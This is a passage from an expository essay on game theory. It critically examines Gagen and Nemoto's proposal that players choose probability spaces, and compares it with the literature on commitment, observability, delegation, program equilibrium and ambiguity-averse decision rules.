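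The copying rule is in the bottom right corner, but every plan in the right-hand column does equally well. The top right corner is "always 1", a plan in which Y's move does not depend on X's. Y therefore gains from having fixed the reply to a 1, whether or not the two moves are linked. "Always 1" also belongs to the space where y is independent of x, but the players get only 2½ each there because Y, while still free to choose q, would abandon "always 1" as soon as X was sure to pick 1.

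### Keeping the entrant out

In the small chain store game, let p be the probability of entry and f the probability that the store fights an entrant. The entrant's expected payoff is p − 2pf and the store's is 1 − p − pf. The standard probability space again leads to entry without a fight, (1, 0).

Gagen and Nemoto then let the store tie "fight" to "enter". The expected payoffs become −p for the entrant and 1 − 2p for the store, so the entrant stays out (p = 0) and the payoffs are (0, 1). If the store instead ties "accept" to "enter", the expected payoffs are p and 1 − p, and the entrant enters, as before. The store compares the three spaces and picks the one in which entry automatically brings a fight.

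They also consider a store that chooses its space at random. Suppose it picks the retaliating space with probability c and the standard one with probability b, and fights with probability f in the standard one. The entrant stays out if c + bf is at least one half. The threshold was the same when the entrant had an opinion about the chance of a fight, because the entrant cares only about the total probability of a fight.

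On this account, a store can deter entry without a series of 20 towns or any uncertainty about its payoffs. Gagen writes that the threat "was not empty", since it changed what a rational entrant does. In this game, the proposal only restores the Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection rules out for relying on a non-credible threat, whereas in the two-stage game it reaches an outcome that no Nash equilibrium supports.

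### Constraints and limits

The mathematical argument for treating the spaces separately begins with isomorphism. Two probability spaces are isomorphic if their outcomes can be paired so that both outcomes in each pair have the same probability, ignoring outcomes with probability zero. Calculations that depend only on those probabilities then give the same answers in both spaces. Gagen's strong isomorphism must also preserve the dimension of a space, which is the number of directions in which its probabilities can vary.

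The argument depends on the extra requirement. Under the textbook definition, a fair coin is isomorphic to a four-sided die that lands on two of its faces half the time each and never on the other two. They differ only in how their probabilities could change, since the coin has one free parameter and the die has three.

Gagen illustrates the difference with the functions x² and xy, which have the same values along the line y = x. One way to find the slope there is to impose the constraint y = x first and then differentiate, which gives 2x. The other is to differentiate xy with respect to x and y separately, which gives y and x, and then let y approach x, so both slopes equal x. At x = 3, the first method gives 6 and the second gives (3, 3).

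These answers are compatible because the methods allow different movements. Someone who moves along the line increases x and y together, so the slopes add up to 6. Gagen lists this "directed" gradient among the correct ways to do the calculation.

The same thing happens at the copying rule in the two-stage game. In the standard space, where q is 0 and r is 1, X's payoff rises with p at a rate of 1, and Y's payoff changes at the usual rates, 1 − p for q and −p for r. Y therefore gains by raising q and lowering r, and so by leaving the copying rule. In the space where y = x, only p can vary, so X's payoff still rises at a rate of 1 but Y's two slopes no longer exist. Gagen and Nemoto are referring to this difference when they write that the same point has different gradients in different spaces. They conclude that a player who examines every payoff but only one gradient at each point has not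 finished optimising.

They compare this with the calculus of variations, which searches for the best curve, such as the shortest path between two points, rather than the best number. In their account, a complete search tries every height and, independently, every slope at each point of the curve. The analogy is loose because in the ordinary calculus of variations the curve determines its slope, so there is no separate slope to choose.

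The results in the two games come from removing options. Describing a choice differently does not by itself change the best result. For example, a player who wants a coin to land on B could toss two coins instead and count a mismatch as B. The player now has two numbers to set instead of one, but can still make B certain by fixing one coin to show heads and the other tails. Gagen works through several such substitutes for a coin, including a quantum system, and the player can make B certain in each.

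### Three dice

The two methods disagree most clearly over a coin, a triangular die and a square die. Gagen asks which gives the highest value of V² times the entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty about which face will appear, and is greatest when all faces are equally likely. V is the size of the region in which the probabilities can vary. A coin has one free probability between 0 and 1, so V is a length of 1. The triangle has two free probabilities whose sum cannot exceed 1, so V is an area of ½. The square has three with the same limit, so V is a volume of 1/6.

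| Die | V | Highest entropy | Highest value of V² × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | log 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Triangle | ½ | log 3 | (log 3)/4 ≈ 0.27 |
| Square | 1/6 | log 4 | (log 4)/36 ≈ 0.04 |

The coin has a higher value than the square die. A player can reach the same result with the square die alone by imposing the constraint that two of its faces never appear and recalculating V for the other two. But a player who treats the coin as a limiting case of the square die, and so searches only the die's full range of probabilities, keeps V at 1/6 throughout and finds a best value of (log 4)/36. At the point where two faces each have probability one half, this player calculates (log 2)/36 instead of the log 2 that a player with an actual coin calculates.

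Gagen attributes the second kind of search to game theory. In Gagen's view, game theorists let uncertainty about which die is in use affect the calculation for each die, while probability theorists keep the two separate.

The example proves that some quantities depend on the space as well as on the probabilities, but it does not show that payoffs in a game are among them. Gagen chose this function because the standard methods of game theory cannot handle it. The function compares a length with an area and a volume, so the ranking depends on the units. If one writes the probabilities as percentages, V is 100 for the coin and about 167,000 for the square, so the square ranks far higher.

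An expected payoff is an average over outcomes and has no gradient term, so it has the same value in any two probability spaces that give the outcomes the same probabilities. To make the gradient matter directly, Gagen invents a game in which a referee pays the player according to it. The player reports p, q and r, and receives 1 minus the squared length of the gradient of the probability that x and y match. In the standard space, the best possible payment is ½. When y is tied to x, a match is certain, so the gradient is zero and the payment is 1. A second invented game pays players according to the brightness gradient of light shining through glass they have painted.

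The advantage disappears with an ordinary payoff. Gagen gives a lone player the payoff 2x + 3y − 4xy, which reaches its maximum of 3 when x is 0 and y is 1. If the player insists on a perfect correlation between x and y, the best expected payoff is 1. It is about 1.40 with a correlation of one half, about 2.03 with one quarter, and 3 with zero or any of the negative values that Gagen tries. A constraint cannot raise a lone player's best payoff, because an unconstrained search already includes everything the constraint allows. In the two-stage game, Y gains from a constraint only because X responds to it.

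### Backward induction and the welded channel

Gagen argues that defenders of the standard theory misapply backward induction if they reply that Y should pick 0 after seeing a 1, whatever Y had planned. If y = x, the game has only one stage, so there is no second decision to optimise. It makes no mathematical sense to fix q and r and then calculate how payoffs change as they vary. Gagen adds that one can optimise two variables separately only if they are independent, which variables linked by y = x are not.

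The first half of this is correct because a fixed number has no rate of change. The second half claims too much, because the standard solution is a plan in which Y always does the opposite of X. There y depends completely on x, and backward induction still finds the solution easily. The method requires that Y be free to set each reply separately, whether or not the replies depend on X's move. The argument then depends on how Y loses that freedom.

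Gagen explains the choice of a probability space with a story. X drops a ball down one of two metal channels. It stops halfway, and Y picks it up and drops it down one of two further channels into a cup that records the result. Before the game, Y welds extensions onto the upper channels so that the ball runs straight through. A ball dropped on side 1 now lands in the cup for (1, 1). X protests that Y has changed the game. Y replies that every move is still there, though some now have probability zero. X sees the welded channel and drops the ball on side 1.

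In the next version, Y works behind a metal shield. X hears sawing and welding but cannot tell whether Y has extended the channels or restored them. Gagen argues that X can still work out which, because Y will have chosen the arrangement with the higher payoff, and extending the channels gives Y 3 instead of 2. Y might also program a random number generator in advance, or give instructions to an agent and leave the room. The welded channel physically forces Y to follow the rule, and X can see it. Behind the shield, neither condition is guaranteed, and the next section tests whether the result holds without them.

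### The other games

Gagen applies the method to several games in which people often do better than the theory predicts. In the trust game, X has 1 unit and can keep it or give it to Y. If X gives it away, it grows to 3 and Y decides how much to return. In the ultimatum game, X proposes how to divide M units, and if Y refuses, neither gets anything. In the public goods game, two players choose at the same time whether to contribute to a common project, and each can then pay 4 to take 8 from the other. In the centipede game, players alternate for six turns, and at each turn the player can stop the game or pass.

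| Game | Standard result | With fixed rules | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | Y returns 2 of the 3 units |
| Ultimatum | M − 1, 1 | 1, M − 1 | Y refuses anything below M − 1 |
| Public goods | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | Each punishes the other for not contributing |
| Centipede | 1, 0 | 6, 5 | Each passes if the other has just passed |

The trust result depends on how X breaks a tie. If Y's rule returned only 1 unit, X would end up with 1 whether or not X handed over the money, and Gagen assumes that X would play safe and keep it. Y's best rule is therefore to return 2. If X handed over the money when indifferent, Y could keep 2 and return 1.

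The public goods game is the first in which both players have a rule to adopt. If only X commits to punishing, Y contributes to avoid the fine and X does not, so the payoffs are (7, 3). If both commit, both contribute and nobody has to pay for a punishment. Adopting the rule raises a player's payoff whether or not the other adopts it, from 3 to 6 if the other does and from 4 to 7 if the other does not.

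The ultimatum result is much less attractive. Y takes nearly everything by fixing a threshold, whereas standard theory gives nearly everything to X. Gagen doesn't defend this as a prediction, since people usually offer closer to half. X might respond by refusing to consider any offer above some limit, and Gagen suggests the two might settle near an even split. But the method doesn't select that split, and Gagen says the analysis is only indicative.

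In the centipede game, the payoffs to X, who moves first, and Y for stopping at turns one to six are (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4), (5, 3) and (4, 6), and passing every time gives (6, 5). Each player would rather stop now than let the other stop at the next turn, so backward induction predicts that X stops at the first turn. Gagen lets X choose whether to link each of two later moves to Y's preceding move, and lets Y choose whether to link each of three moves to X's, which makes 4 × 8 = 32 combinations. When both players link every move they can, X's opening pass leads to a pass at every later turn.

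The players can reach (6, 5) with much less copying. If Y fixes only the last move, as a pass, then X gets 6 by passing at turn five and 5 by stopping there. Ordinary backward induction then favours passing at every earlier turn too, so the result is still (6, 5). But if X copies throughout, Y does better to leave the last move free, stop at turn six and collect 6 instead of 5. So the combination in which everyone copies is not stable when players can switch spaces, though a stable combination can also produce (6, 5).

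The last of the games is the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects in every round and defecting always pays more within a single round. Gagen's spaces include independent choices in every round, constant defection, "Markovian" play, in which a move may depend on the round just before, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The book takes a single round first and then two, and a version of the two-round case is easy to work by hand. Suppose a round pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can leave both moves free or fix the second as a copy of the other's first:

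| | Y leaves both free | Y copies in round two |
|---|---|---|
| **X leaves both free** | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| **X copies in round two** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

If both players copy, one who defects first gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, so both cooperate twice. If only X copies, X defects first, since Y will defect in round two regardless. Y cooperates first so that X will have to cooperate in round two, and each player gets a payoff of 5 in one of the rounds. As in the public goods game, adopting the rule is better whatever the other player does. Standard theory predicts defection in both rounds, because a player not bound by the rule would defect in the second.

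Cooperation in this table, like deterrence in the chain store game, requires neither generosity nor limits on the players' reasoning, whereas other explanations of cooperation rely on limited memory. Gagen instead finds the limit in conventional analysis, which restricts the range of probability models players consider. Gagen speaks of lifting these "implicit conventional bounds on rationality" by letting players consider other probability spaces. In this account, a player with unbounded capacity searches among spaces as well as within each one.

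### Partial correlation

The rules in these games are all-or-nothing, and Gagen admits that the method does not extend to rules in between. In principle, a player should also consider every intermediate correlation between x and y, from −1 to +1. But Y cannot fix an intermediate correlation alone, because it also depends on how often X picks 1. Suppose Y's urns give a 1 with probability one quarter after X picks 0 and three quarters after X picks 1. If X picks 1 half the time, the correlation between their moves is 0.5. If X picks 1 only a tenth of the time, the correlation falls to about 0.33 with the same urns.

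X and Y would have to agree on a value, but they cannot communicate. If they assume different values, their constraints contradict each other. Even if they used the same value, the expected payoffs would no longer have the mathematical form that Nash's existence theorem relies on, so there might be no equilibrium. Gagen thinks it more likely than not that no acceptable method exists for the general case, and sees this as the extra difficulty that von Neumann and Morgenstern expected in strategic problems.

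Under the proposal, players must therefore search a collection of probability spaces that nobody knows how to search. There are uncountably many possible spaces, and Gagen analyzes three of them in the chain store game, nine in one treatment of the two-stage game and 32 combinations in the centipede game. A player who has compared a few spaces can identify the best of those, but has no proof that no untried space is better. Gagen finds the same gap in the standard theory. Gagen calls that theory "incomplete, rather than wrong" and expects new equilibria only in games with several players and several stages.

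Correlation may also be the wrong way to sort the spaces. In an appendix, Gagen gives the example of a number x that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, with y equal to x². The value of x determines y, but their correlation is zero. Mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, is positive here. However, when y copies x in the two-stage game, the mutual information changes with p, so a player could not use a fixed value of it to define the copying space.

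Gagen leaves open how a fixed rule such as y = x relates to a correlation between random quantities. In the proposal's main result, X is certain to pick 1, so both moves are always 1 and their correlation is undefined because neither varies. Y's rule still specifies what Y would do after a 0, but no statistic computed from the actual moves could reveal it.

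## Binding oneself to a rule before play

By welding the channels together before play, Y gives up the ability to choose differently later. Game theorists call this a commitment, and they had studied it for decades before Gagen and Nemoto made their proposal. If choosing a probability space is just another way to make a commitment, the proposal's results should hold in exactly the cases where commitments work.

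### What tying y to x removes

Each space that Gagen offers Y is part of the square with sides q and r. Fixing both replies leaves a single corner, fixing one leaves an edge, and ignoring X's move leaves the diagonal where q equals r. Copying X was already one of Y's four pure strategies, so tying y to x adds no outcome to the game. It removes Y's other three pure strategies, including the two that Y would be tempted to switch to once X has picked 1.

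The gradient differs for the same reason. Y can no longer change q or r in the tied space, so Y's slopes disappear. Gagen also points out that comparing expected payoffs at two points amounts to evaluating a gradient, because the payoffs are linear in each probability. One can therefore leave out the calculus and ask whether Y can still move from the copying corner to the opposite one. If so, Y gains 1 by moving, whatever X picks. Otherwise, something must be preventing the move, and one can't tell what it is from the equation y = x.

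Economists have also studied players who rule out some options in advance and choose among the rest later. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier let a leader commit to one subset of the possible actions from a given collection. If the subsets divide the actions into neighbouring intervals, the leader's payoff lies between the payoffs from simultaneous moves and full commitment. With other collections, the leader may do worse than in any equilibrium with simultaneous moves. Gagen argues that a player loses nothing by considering extra spaces. This is true for Y in the two-stage game, because Y can always leave both replies free, but not for every set of opportunities to commit.

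### If X can see the rule

Suppose Y fixes q and r for good and X sees both numbers before moving. X gets 3 − q by picking 0 and 1 + 3r by picking 1, so X picks 1 if r is above (2 − q)/3. Y gets 4 − r when X picks 1 and at most 2 when X picks 0. Y therefore wants X to pick 1, with r as low as possible. Setting q to 1 helps by lowering the threshold for r to one third.

| Rule that X sees | X picks | X gets | Y gets |
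|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Opposite of X | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy X | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 after a 0; 1 with probability 0.4 after a 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 after a 0; 1 with probability ⅓ after a 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3⅔ if X picks 1 |

In the last row, X is indifferent, and Y gets 3⅔ only if X picks 1. A cautious Y could set r to 0.34, which gives X a small reason to pick 1 and lowers Y's payoff by less than 0.01.

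Y's best commitment is therefore to answer a 0 with a 1 and usually answer a 1 with a 0, rather than to copy X. If X randomised, their moves would be negatively correlated. This rule gives X a payoff of 2, the same as under backward induction. Gagen's nine combinations omit it because they never fix a reply at a probability between 0 and 1, and a Y who is still free to choose r will set it to 0. If players really searched every space, they would find the better rule, and the proposal would predict payoffs of 2 for X and about 3⅔ for Y instead of (4, 3).

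X must also be able to inspect the urn without seeing which marble Y will draw. If Y draws in advance and shows X the result, Y averages only 2⅓. One time in three, the marble commits Y to "always 1", so X picks 1 and Y gets 3. The other two times, it commits Y to "opposite of X", so X picks 0 and Y gets 2.

### If X cannot see the rule

Now suppose Y is bound to a rule just as firmly, but X can't see the rule. X's move then can't depend on it, so the players face the original game again. Y does best to answer a 1 with a 0, and every Nash equilibrium gives (2, 2).

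Gagen's comparison of spaces gives Y 3 for copying, with X picking 1, and 2 for the standard space, with X picking 0. If X's move stays the same, Y gets less from copying than from doing the opposite, 3 instead of 4 when X picks 1 and 1 instead of 2 when X picks 0. Gagen and Nemoto say that the players choose their spaces simultaneously and without knowing each other's choice, so X's move has to stay the same in the comparison. Y can copy without any message from X, but X has no reason to pick 1 without knowing something about Y's rule.

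In the small chain store game, secrecy matters less. "Stay out" and "fight if entered" already form a Nash equilibrium, although not a subgame-perfect one. If the entrant expects a fight and stays out, the store gets 1 under any rule, so a store that has secretly bound itself to fight could not have done better with another rule. Subgame perfection no longer rules out the threat, because the store has no later choice to make. But deterrence is not the only possible result under a secret rule, since entry and acceptance also form an equilibrium.

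The secret threat is also fragile. Suppose an entrant who means to stay out enters by mistake with a small probability ε. A secret rule of fighting then lowers the store's expected payoff by ε compared with accepting, and it deters nobody, because the entrant never learns of it. If the entrant can see the rule, the store expects a payoff of 1 − 2ε if it promises to fight and 0 if it promises to accept.

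### Gagen's replies

In 1960, Thomas Schelling identified two conditions for a commitment to be useful. According to the summary in Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), the commitment must be irreversible, and the player must communicate it reliably to the rival. Gagen replies to doubts about each condition.

Critics object that Y will think again after seeing X's move. Gagen answers that this assumes the standard space, and that a Y who adopts the copying space has "freely chosen not to have a choice in the second stage". This describes a successful commitment but doesn't explain how Y makes one. Someone who plans with the equation y = x can still pick up the ball and drop it down the other channel. In the welded version, the equation only describes the result. The metal prevents a change of mind, because the ball runs straight through before Y could use the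 hacksaw from the same toolkit.

Standard theory can handle the weld if it is part of the game. Suppose Y moves first and either welds the channels so that y = x or leaves them alone, and X sees which. Backward induction then favours welding, because X responds by picking 1 and Y gets 3, whereas Y gets only 2 by leaving the channels alone. Gagen challenges anyone who thinks Y cannot vary the space to prove it. But whether Y can weld the channels depends on the rules and the equipment, so a theorist has to settle it by describing the game correctly. In the original description, Y chooses after X, with both moves open and no earlier opportunity to close one.

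On communication, Gagen replies that X can deduce the copying rule from Y's payoffs without seeing it. But if X accepts this, Y can follow the same reasoning, predict that X will pick 1, and build the opposite rule behind the shield, which gives Y 4 and X 1. X can foresee this too. The deduction fails because it leads X to pick 1, and copying is then a bad choice for Y. Copying therefore violates Gagen's requirement that players "must optimize their choices given the choices made by their opponent".

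In Gagen's story, an agent carries out Y's instructions after Y leaves the room. Y can then no longer change the rule, but X still cannot see it. If X is going to pick 1, Y should tell the agent to answer with 0.

A rule that X can see works as a message. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with two people looking for treasure. It lies in one of three places with equal probability, and both people must go there to dig it up. They live at two different places among the three, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own. Without communication, they can succeed at most two times in three. They always succeed if each can choose a visible rule, "stubborn" or "flexible". A person with treasure at home chooses "stubborn" and stays there, and the other, who has chosen "flexible", joins them. If both choose "flexible", they meet at the third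 place. Their choice of rules conveys all the information they need without words. X would have to learn about Y's rule in a similar way.

### Commitments that X sees imperfectly

Many real commitments are only partly visible to others. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the follower observes eliminates the advantage of moving first. Bagwell's example, whose payoffs appear in Turocy (2016), *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, creates the same incentives as the two-stage game if Y can bind only to copying or to its opposite. Adding 2 to each of Y's payoffs gives the leader's payoffs in Bagwell's example, and the follower, like X, gains or loses 1 by changing moves.

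Suppose X gets a report on Y's rule that is right 99% of the time. If X is certain that Y copies, X will dismiss a report of "opposite" as an error and pick 1 anyway. Y can then switch to the opposite rule and collect 4, so X's certainty was unjustified. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, Y does the opposite and X picks 0 regardless of the report.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium, Y copies with probability 0.99. X always picks 1 after a report of "copy" and picks 1 about 49% of the time after a report of "opposite". X is willing to randomise after a report of "opposite" because that report is equally likely to be true or false. Y is willing to randomise because copying raises the chance that X picks 1 by one half, which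 offsets the 1 that Y loses by copying. Y's expected payoff is 2.99, almost the full 3.

Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. There is also an equilibrium where Y rarely copies, so very different results are possible with noise. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) finds that, except for special payoffs, a game with small noise always has an equilibrium close to at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise.

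Huck and Müller ran a similar game with students in Berlin, with 20 leaders in each version and a new partner in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose the committed action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell's equilibrium without randomisation predicts that no leader would choose it, while the equilibrium described by van Damme and Hurkens predicts that 99% would with 1% noise and 90% with 10% noise. The leaders' choices moved towards the second prediction as they gained experience. When followers could see the leaders' moves perfectly, 15 leaders chose the committed action in the first round and 14 in the fifth. Huck and Müller suspect that some of these leaders were bored.

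A cost of observing creates a similar problem. If X is certain that Y copies, X has no reason to pay to check, and if X doesn't check, Y has no reason to copy. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's action. But Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower in a contest choose how precise a signal to pay for, and finds an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves the whole value of commitment.

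*The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, as in quantal-response equilibrium, where players choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. This is the opposite of Gagen's account, in which the gain from a fixed rule comes from players with fewer limits.

### Delegation to agents

A player can commit by hiring someone else to play, with instructions that nobody can withdraw. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai studied this in *Observable Contracts* (1991), where the rival must be able to see the contract. Kalai and colleagues restate the theorem that if a pair of pure strategies is better for both players than some pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, delegation has an equilibrium with that pair's payoffs. The pair in which X picks 1 and Y copies qualifies, because (4, 3) is better for both players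 than (2, 2).

Hidden contracts are more controversial. Kalai and colleagues report that Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro argued in 1985 that unobserved delegation could not really change a game's equilibrium. In 1993, Fershtman and Kalai argued that it could change payoffs drastically when considering only perfect equilibria. The two small games help explain how both could be right. In the two-stage game, hidden contracts leave every Nash equilibrium at (2, 2). In the chain store game, they also create no new Nash equilibrium, but they can answer the objection that the store would back down from its threat to fight.

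### Conditional commitments

Y's copying rule responds to a move that X has already made. When players move at the same time, rules that respond to each other can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Likewise, if one player commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to mismatching, no pair of moves can satisfy both commitments. In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to avoid this circularity with an infinite hierarchy, in which rules at each level respond to rules at the level below.

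Kalai and colleagues use a simpler method. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects a move based on the device the opponent chose. In their example, a divorcing couple play a prisoner's dilemma through lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by hiring someone else. The lawyers must recognise each other's type, but they don't need to predict each other's moves.

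The theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many strategies. With a suitable set of devices, the players can reach any average of the game's outcomes that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the opponent could force on them. This holds even if players may refuse to commit and keep their moves private. In the two-stage game that payoff is 2 for each player, so the possible results include (2, 2), (4, 3), (2, 3⅔) and everything between them. In the small chain store game it is 0, so anything from peaceful entry to complete deterrence is possible. Visible conditional commitments can support the results that Gagen and Nemoto want, but they support so many others that the theory makes no definite prediction.

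Some of these results require the players to randomise together. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If both give way, they get nothing. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If they randomise separately and with the same odds, they can get at most 3⅛ each on average, whereas a fair draw to decide who fights would give them an average of 5 each. Kalai and colleagues let the players make this draw themselves by each submitting a number between 0 and 1. The devices add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. If one player chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other submits, so neither player can bias the draw.

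A related result covers private information, such as a store's hidden costs. According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), players who make conditional commitments after learning their types can reach every feasible payoff that gives each type at least what it can secure and gives no player an incentive to misrepresent their type.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players submit computer programs that can read each other's text before choosing a move. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and each gets 3 with the payoffs used earlier. If only one does, the other player faces a defector and gets at most 1. The game has only one round, so cooperation doesn't depend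 on future punishment.

Tennenholtz extends this to other games with a longer program that also checks which player it represents. If the programs match, a version for the two-stage game could have X pick 1 and Y copy X. Otherwise, X would pick 0 and Y would do the opposite of X. Neither player could get more than 2 by submitting a different program, so both would submit the shared one and get (4, 3). Each program must have access to the other's full text, and both must finish running.

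In general, these programs can reach any payoffs that the players could produce by randomising separately, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. The devices of Kalai and colleagues can reach more payoffs because players also randomise when choosing devices, which allows the joint draw.

Under the test for identical text, two programs with the same behaviour would fail to cooperate if one contained an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing its text. Such programs treat opponents that behave the same in the same way.

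Letting players read each other's programs does not force them to cooperate either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium survives if the players submit programs that ignore their input and always play the equilibrium action. In the two-stage game, X can submit "pick 0" and Y can submit "do the opposite of X", and neither gains by changing programs, so (2, 2) remains an equilibrium. A visible weld gives a stronger result, because once X has seen that Y must copy, X's only best move is 1.

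## Acting on a set of models without averaging them

If Y has not committed to a rule, or X cannot see it, X can rely only on beliefs about Y. In the earlier example, X gave a weight of w to the model in which Y copies and 1 − w to the one in which Y does the opposite, and picked 1 if w was above one half. But X may have no reason to prefer one value of w over another. X can then keep both models and use a decision rule that does not average them.

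The standard argument for acting on a set of models without averaging them comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, describe a version with two urns, each holding 100 red or black balls. Urn A has 50 of each colour, while the mix in urn B is unknown. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No probability fits these preferences, because each colour in urn B would need a probability below one half to be less attractive than an even chance, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

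Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and a dislike of it ambiguity aversion.

### Two decision rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by the lowest expected payoff in the set. If U(a, m) is the expected payoff of action a under model m, the worst-case rule gives each action this value:

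V(a) = the minimum of U(a, m) over all models m in the set

In the two-stage game, if X picks 0, X gets 3 when Y copies and 2 when Y does the opposite. If X picks 1, the payoffs in those cases are 4 and 1. The minimum is 2 for picking 0 and 1 for picking 1, so X picks 0. This choice doesn't depend on the weight w, so X would pick 0 even if copying seemed almost certain.

The rule doesn't always favour 0. Suppose X has evidence that Y always answers a 0 with a 1 and copies a 1 with a probability between 40% and 90%. Picking 1 is then worth at least 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2, which is more than 2. The choice depends on which models are in the set, which the rule doesn't determine. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had such a set. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a random draw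 between them at least as much as either one. In urn B, for example, tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

Less extreme caution is possible under the smooth rule of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The player puts a weight μ(m) on each model, but transforms each model's expected payoff with an increasing function φ before averaging:

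V(a) = the sum of μ(m) × φ(U(a, m)) over all models m

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary Bayesian averaging. If φ flattens out as payoffs rise, a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another. With a square root for φ, picking 1 is worth 2w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + w to X, and picking 0 is worth about 1.73w + 1.41(1 − w) = 1.41 + 0.32w. X therefore picks 1 only if w is above about 0.61. At w = 0.55, a player who averages expects 2.65 from picking 1 and 2.55 from picking 0, and so picks 1. The square-root player values these options the same as guaranteed payoffs of about 2.40 and 2.53, and so picks 0.

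Another common choice is φ(u) = −e^(−αu), where a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. X then picks 1 if w is above 1/(1 + e^(−2α)):

| α | Weight on copying needed to pick 1 |
|---|---|
| Near 0 (averaging) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.98 |

As α grows, the threshold approaches 1 and the smooth rule approaches the worst-case rule. Klibanoff and colleagues see an advantage in separating what the player believes, described by μ, from how much the player dislikes ambiguity, described by φ. Under the worst-case rule, a larger set of models could mean less information, more caution or both, so a theorist cannot vary information and caution separately.

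These thresholds apply when X picks a definite move. If X instead picks 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is 3 + p against a copier and 2 − p against an opposer. The worst-case player still chooses p = 0, since randomising only lowers the minimum. The square-root player prefers to randomise when w is between about 0.55 and 0.67. At w = 0.6, the best value of p is about 0.46. But X must then play whichever move is drawn, even though 0 would look slightly better than 1 once the draw is over.

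### When several players face ambiguity

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do, so no ambiguity about their strategies can remain. *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji, 2019) describes two responses to this restriction. One, taken by Peter Klibanoff and K. C. Lo in separate 1996 papers and by others, is to allow ambiguity in players' beliefs about each other's strategies. Each player still chooses a best reply to those beliefs, but the beliefs no longer have to match the others' actual strategies, as they must in a Nash equilibrium.

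This kind of ambiguity supports the backward-induction result for X. X could pick 1 under the worst-case rule only by excluding Y's actual best reply from the set.

In the small chain store game, ambiguity can keep the entrant out. An entrant that considers a price war possible and judges each choice by its worst case compares −1 from entering with a certain 0 from staying out. It stays out, even if it thinks a price war unlikely and the store would in fact accept entry. The store gets its favourite result without a reputation or a commitment. However, an entrant that knows the store's payoffs and believes the store is rational can rule out a price war, so the result holds only if the entrant has some reason to keep the price-war model in its set.

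Hanany and colleagues put the ambiguity elsewhere, in facts such as a rival's costs. Players correctly predict what the others would do given each fact, but are unsure of the odds of the facts. Their main example has two small countries negotiating peace, with a large country that wants them to succeed. If either walks out, the talks break down, and the large country can punish one of them without knowing which one walked out. The small countries' payoffs are:

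| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, with country 1 favoured | 5 | 4 |
| Peace, with country 2 favoured | 4 | 5 |
| Breakdown, with country 1 punished | 0 | 10 |
| Breakdown, with country 2 punished | 10 | 0 |
| Breakdown, with neither punished | 6 | 6 |

The two countries get a total payoff of 9 from peace and at least 10 from a breakdown. If both calculate their expected payoffs using the same probabilities, at least one expects more from a breakdown than from peace and walks out. No threat of random punishment can prevent this.

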